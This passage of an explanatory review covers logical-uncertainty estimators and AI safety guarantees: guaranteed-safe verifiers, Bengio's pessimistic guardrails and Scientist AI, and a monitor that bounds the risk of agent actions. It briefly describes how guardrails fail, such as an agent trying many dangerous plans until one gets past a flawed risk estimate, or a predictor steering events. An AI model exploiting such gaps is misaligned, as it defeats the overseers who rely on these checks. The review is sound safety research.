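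None of these results gives a date, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general formula for one can exist. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every level below 1 dollar, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. The program could then search for a proof while also checking, for each level, whether the price was ever at or below it after the computed day. One of these searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below 1 dollar. The program could therefore decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible in general.

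A logical inductor also remains a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days, so the first million days of prices could be nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians make educated guesses. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the probability of both. If we later notice a connection, we revise the estimate.

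Their main example is the number of *twin primes*, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives about N/ln²N pairs below N. For N = 1,000,000 that is 5,239. Using the density 1/ln x at each number x, instead of 1/ln N throughout, raises this to 6,247. Further arguments then change the estimate:

| Argument added | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
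|---|---|
| None, beyond the density of primes | 6,247 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility of x and x + 2 by 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by every other prime | 8,248 |
| *True count* | *8,169* |

Both numbers are odd half the time, rather than the quarter of the time that independence would imply, so the estimate doubles. A third of the time, neither number is divisible by 3. Independence would imply 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for all primes together multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

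The point about odd numbers is valid, but on its own it more than doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues expect that any estimator will sometimes become less accurate when it takes a valid argument into account.

Overlooking a connection can be much more serious. The same presumption also gives an estimate of 6,247 for the pairs of primes below a million that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. By this reasoning, the probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1 for both kinds of pair. That probability accounts for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

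The method also works for circuits with too many inputs to try. SHA-256 is a standard program that turns data into 256 scrambled bits. To estimate whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros, Christiano and colleagues assume that the inputs to each operation are independent of each other, as are the output bits and the results for different inputs. Each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs then has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

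They call a program that reasons this way a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker, by comparison, gives no verdict until it has a complete proof. They list six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates (and likewise for multiples).
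- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

These rules are easy to break. Suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the four combinations. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they weren't sure that the six would be enough.

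Later work looked for better conditions. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes an informal hope about circuits of yes/no operations: if a circuit always outputs 1, some argument makes this plausible, while for most other circuits no such argument exists. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimates of some kind are 10 per cent too low, it should already have raised them. The martingale test for language models rests on a similar idea.

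This principle is hard to state formally. One attempt, based on the accuracy of the estimates, ran into obstacles with the average product of normal variables and with the permanent of a matrix, even when the set of arguments was small and simple, according to the accompanying *Research update*. *Research update* rejects that version and leaves open what the right formal statement is.

### Beating random sampling

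In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind this work, adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks (*ARC progress update*, 2025). People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to work out the answer from the network's weights instead.

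The underlying conjecture, which *Low probability estimation* explains, is the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the structure of the computation can estimate it at least as well. The algorithm may need an explanation of that structure as an extra input. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts that this explanation could be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network, since only the algorithm has to read it.

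A single unit of a network shows why this can work. Suppose its input is standard normal, and it outputs the input when positive and 0 otherwise. A short calculation gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random inputs has a standard error of 0.006. Units in the next layer receive weighted sums of many such outputs. In a wide network with random weights these sums are close to normal, so a program can repeat the calculation layer by layer. It can also keep track of *cumulants*, which extend the mean and variance to describe skew and more complicated dependence.

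*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops methods for wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks made of successive layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks the estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice, without running the network.

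This is progress, but presuming independence is safest for random weights, because training hasn't yet created dependencies among them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the methods must handle trained networks to be useful. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that they must also handle realistic inputs, such as the ones ChatGPT receives, which nobody can describe with a simple formula.

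Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights is attractive mainly for rare events. If a network does something unacceptable on one input in a billion, a million random runs have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the weights might not have that limit.

### What a user could verify

These standards differ in what they compare a program with, and in whether anyone could tell that a particular program meets them.

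| Standard | A program is correct relative to | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Every program the machine can run | Yes for a few simple procedures, but rarely otherwise |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Every fast rival, on average over many questions | Only with a proof of hardness, which usually needs unproven assumptions |
| Logical induction | Every fast trader, over unlimited time | By a proof about the program, but never from its prices |
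| Heuristic estimator | Conditions of coherence, given a set of arguments | In principle by proof, but the conditions are unsettled |
| Matching sampling | Random sampling at the same cost | By proof for some networks, or by experiment |

If a machine will only ever be asked whether the number on the car, 7,614,829, is prime, a bounded-optimal program just prints the stored answer. A logical inductor's price for "7,614,829 is prime" could be anything on a given day, and an optimal estimator has to do well only on average over many numbers. Only a heuristic estimator would be expected to give this particular number a 24 per cent chance of being prime, based on the density of primes and the fact that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and to change that estimate when someone points out that 271 is a factor. Heuristic estimation also has the least complete theory of these standards.

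Showing that a program fails a standard can be easier than showing that it meets one. A single better program for the same machine and task proves that a program is not boundedly optimal. But to prove that an estimator is not optimal, a rival must stay better as the questions grow, which no finite set of tests can establish. Similarly, a trader who profits from a market for a million days does not prove that the market isn't a logical inductor.

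The comparison with sampling is the easiest to test. On a small enough network, a very long sampling run gives nearly the exact average, and both methods can be scored against it. That check takes too much computation for very rare events, where an alternative to sampling would be most valuable.

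## Which guarantees could support trust in an AI system that reasons under uncertainty?

Some AI safety researchers want a calculated probability of harm to decide whether an AI system may act. An error in the calculation could then be as dangerous as a fault in the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world,
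- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects,
- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model might cover roads, weather and other drivers. The specification might be rules about collisions and lawful driving, and the verifier might prove an upper bound on the probability that the car breaks a rule.

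### A scale for verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Inference methods can be ranked in much the same way, as the last column shows.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Inference method with a similar guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Mean-field marginals |
| 1–5 | Tests and automated searches for failures | Simulation-based calibration |
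| 6–7 | Coverage of every possible input, but only if it runs forever | Gibbs sampling |
| 8 | A limit on what remains uncovered after a finite run | Langevin sampling from a strongly log-concave posterior |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | GuBPI's interval bounds |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | Bounding the triangle by hand from two of its states |

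The definition of a guaranteed safe system in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which a verifier at level 6 can provide, but the paper also says that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. The second statement is the better guide. The Gibbs sampler that starts at all-no on the triangle at w = 100 has a level 6 guarantee, but most of its runs still give an estimate of 0 after 1,000 updates. If that estimate were the probability that an action causes harm, a system relying on those runs would approve the action.

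A strong verifier also can't make up for a weak world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that systems dealing with people or economies will have to learn their world models at least partly from data. Since exact Bayesian learning is intractable, they suggest generative flow networks or sequential Monte Carlo, which should approach the exact posterior as computation grows. A level 9 verifier would then prove a bound on failures according to a world model that would match the exact posterior only with unlimited computation.

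One recommendation is to include doubts about the world model in the calculation. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps under that model is guaranteed only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe.

Deployers can already get formal guarantees for narrow systems in known surroundings. Engineers routinely write formal specifications for automatic controllers, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a safe region. Nobody has a comparable specification for the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague and that a robust definition would need a very detailed world model.

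### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work out what a verifier could prove if the world model is a posterior over many theories. Each theory gives probabilities for the observations and for harm from any proposed action. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. A *guardrail* blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold.

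Bengio and colleagues predict harm using the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. Averaging the theories' predictions may underestimate the harm, because the true theory may be in a minority. Using the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe, but it would nearly always predict disaster. They prove two theorems with different definitions of "plausible". Both require a list of theories that is finite or can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, an assumption called *realizability*.

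The first theorem is for observations that are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and uses that theory's prediction of harm. With probability 1, there is some number of observations after which this prediction is never below the true probability of harm. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays so. Any theory that then has a higher product must predict more harm, since its posterior probability is no higher.

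The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

The second theorem removes both problems. It concerns the quantity 1 / (posterior probability of the true theory). Suppose a coin is fair under the true theory and lands heads 90 per cent of the time under its only rival, and each theory starts with probability 1/2. The quantity starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's probability falls to 0.357 and the quantity rises to 2.8. After tails, the probability rises to 0.833 and the quantity falls to 1.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 2 again.

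A *supermartingale* is a quantity that never rises on average. If it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability is such a quantity, so with probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior.

The guardrail can rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory. When it does, the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts is at least the true probability, for every action at every time.

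Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes/no values, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible settings of the hidden values, all equally probable at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guardrail did roughly as well as one that averaged over the posterior.

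### The true theory has to be on the list

The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can check realizability independently, because that would require verifying that the list contains a theory that models the world correctly wherever harm is possible. According to the essay, this is the original safety problem again, and the bound has no fallback if realizability fails.

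The essay is right about the bound on harm. A weaker result still holds. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory can predict the data well and still be wrong about harm. Suppose no theory on the list allows for two cleaning products to react to produce a toxic gas, and the data contain no case of anyone mixing them. The posterior concentrates on the theory that predicts everything else best, and even the most pessimistic theory on the list predicts that mixing the products is safe.

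One response is to make the list enormous, for example by including every theory expressible as a computer program and giving shorter programs higher priors. This makes realizability plausible, but it weakens the bound. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. A copy of the true theory with 20 extra bits that add a prediction of disaster from the next action fits all the past data equally well. It keeps about a millionth of the true theory's probability however much data arrives, so the guardrail keeps the copy and blocks the action.

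Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. For now, a deployer could rely on the second theorem only where a program can compute the posterior exactly and the list of theories is short and known to be complete, such as the possible faults of a simple machine.

### When an approximation drops a theory

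Both theorems use the exact posterior. Suppose that a theory with a posterior probability of 5 per cent predicts a 30 per cent chance of harm from some action, and all the other theories predict 0.1 per cent. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimate above 1 per cent. An approximation that drops the minority theory reverses the decision:

| Estimated probability of harm | Exact posterior | Approximation |
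|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory | 30% | 0.1% |
| Decision | Block | Allow |

If the exact posterior is calibrated and the system approves 1,000 actions like this one, about 16 will cause harm, while the approximation predicts that only one will.

An approximation q that gives zero probability to a theory with 5 per cent posterior probability, and rescales the rest of the posterior p to sum to one, is still very good by the usual measures. Its total variation distance from p is 0.05, and KL(q‖p) is 0.051 nats. Variational inference is prone to omitting theories in this way, and a Markov chain can do so too if the run is much shorter than its mixing time. Even independent draws from the exact posterior would miss the theory 36 per cent of the time in a sample of 20, though only 0.6 per cent of the time in a sample of 100.

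A proven error bound would restore the guarantee. If the approximation is within total variation distance ε of the posterior, the exact average probability of harm is at most the approximate average plus ε. To approve an action with an estimate of 0.1 per cent under a limit of 1 per cent, ε must be at most 0.009. The pessimistic guardrail needs a much smaller ε, because the approximation could give the true theory a probability of zero unless ε is less than δ times that theory's prior. In the game with explosions, ε must be below 0.00005.

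Few models have error bounds that strong, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can provide them for every model. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference and Monte Carlo methods but name the effect of approximation error as another open problem. They also warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. If a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 different dangerous plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

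### Could training make coordinated errors unlikely?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Bengio's Scientist AI, argues that training is unlikely to produce the pattern of errors that would cause serious harm. It makes this argument instead of bounding a network's error.

Their proposed predictor is a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate facts from claims. For example, a flat-earth web page becomes a record that a certain group claimed in 2025 that the earth is flat. The predictor is meant to explain what people write instead of imitating it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, cites an Anthropic finding that AI systems are more likely to reproduce undesirable behaviours if their training text mentions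 those behaviours.

Training also never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, a condition called *consequence-invariance*. When the predictor is in use, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it with this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, as calculated from the exact posterior. The main theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss:

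probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the argument depends on a tiny R and a modest C.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated underestimates. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the 10,000 errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training favours the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

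The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in approximate inference can be strongly dependent. A network that has dropped a theory about how chatbots harm people will underestimate the danger every time that theory matters, so one omission could produce all 10,000 errors without any hidden goal. If 1 per cent of the predictors in some band have this omission, R is at least 0.01.

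Training may not correct such an omission quickly. With log loss, answering 0.1 per cent when the exact probability is 1.6 per cent raises the average loss by only about 0.03 nats. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about safety, which should help, but they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

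Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The paper suggests training many networks and looking for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Assumptions, objections and replies

Besides a small R and a modest C, the safety case assumes that training is consequence-invariant, which is hard to test from a network's behaviour. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events. The accuracy argument again requires realizability, meaning that at least one of the causal models considered is correct.

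The theorem measures danger by the exact posterior, so a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly does not count as dangerous, even if the posterior gives too little probability to a real hazard.

A further assumption is that the exact posterior would be safe with the guardrail in place. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and the effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent. Given this assumption, there is also a simpler result that requires no claim about C or R. As the predictor approaches the exact posterior, the whole system becomes as safe as the posterior would make it. This guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover the intermediate predictors produced during training.

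One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses a fixed dataset, so influencing later events can't improve a predictor's score during training. The effects of its answers can enter only the data for a later run, as ordinary records. This is a good answer for a single run, as long as nobody selects among trained networks by how well they perform in use.

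Another objection, which the forum writer raymond d raised against an earlier version of the proposal, is that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever its world model doesn't match reality. The 2026 paper accepts that the predictor will forecast the effects of its own answers. The proposed training treats each answer as an outside intervention and sends no training signal back through it, which removes one incentive to steer events. This doesn't rule out systematic mismatches that happen to have the same effect, and the size of R depends partly on how common they are.

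A network might also contain knowledge that its answers don't express. The design requires the predictor to use explicit statements as explanations and to assign them probabilities that affect the final answer. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves the problem only partly, because some internal knowledge may not be expressible in words. For the rest of the problem, they rely on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

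*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) adds that no theorem about training can stop people from building an agent around the predictor. It leaves the safety of such agents for later work and excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

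A deployer can't rely on this safety case yet. The paper specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and nobody has measured C or R. Developers could adopt one of the paper's design rules now, by never training a risk estimator on the consequences of its own estimates.

### Bounds that hold whatever the correlations

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower aim and a method that already runs. Its monitor checks the actions of an AI agent that uses tools such as file commands and email. Before each action, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the action would break a security policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

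In their main example, an agent removes sensitive details from file A, adds the contents of file B, and emails the result to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail only when file A is sensitive, and only when file B is not. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest value consistent with the three numbers. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30 per cent or more would let this email through if it assumed independence.

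Assuming that failures are independent can greatly underestimate the probability that they happen together. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, and each run has a 0.1 probability of failing, independence gives a probability of 0.01 that both fail. But a tool that misses an unusual phone number the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability could be as high as 0.1.

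Finding the exact worst case means searching all joint distributions that fit the known probabilities, which is too slow for a monitor that has to check each action. The monitor instead solves a smaller problem that uses only the probabilities of single variables and pairs. Every joint distribution that fits the known probabilities also meets the smaller problem's constraints, so the maximum of the smaller problem is at least the true worst case. Tree-reweighted message passing gives an upper bound for a similar reason. The monitor's approximation may lead it to block a safe action, but it can't make a risk look smaller than it is, unlike the approximation that dropped a theory.

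The theorem concerns the exact maximum of the smaller problem. A numerical solver only approximates that maximum, so a strict guarantee would need a margin for numerical error.

In tests on short sequences of shell commands, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the 50 per cent limit, and no others. Sampling under the independence assumption missed about 30 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked. The monitor took 0.22 seconds on average. Solko-Breslin and colleagues left out tasks too large for the exact calculation and used randomly generated error rates for the classifiers and redaction tools. The results therefore show how well the monitor matches the exact bound but do not show how many real leaks it would prevent.

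A deployer can use such a bound today for short tasks with a fixed set of well-understood tools. They have to measure how often each tool fails. For example, no failures in 1,000 independent trials gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, if the trials resemble actual use. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't affect the failure rates, so it doesn't cover text written to fool the classifier. Each tool also needs a rule for how it passes on sensitive data, and nobody can write that rule in advance for scripts that an agent creates itself.

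Long tasks are harder because the upper bound on the probability of a leak grows as the agent combines more files. With 400 files, each with up to a 0.3 per cent chance of being sensitive, the bound reaches 100 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under independence. The monitor would then block the action or ask a person to approve it, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can cause fatigue.
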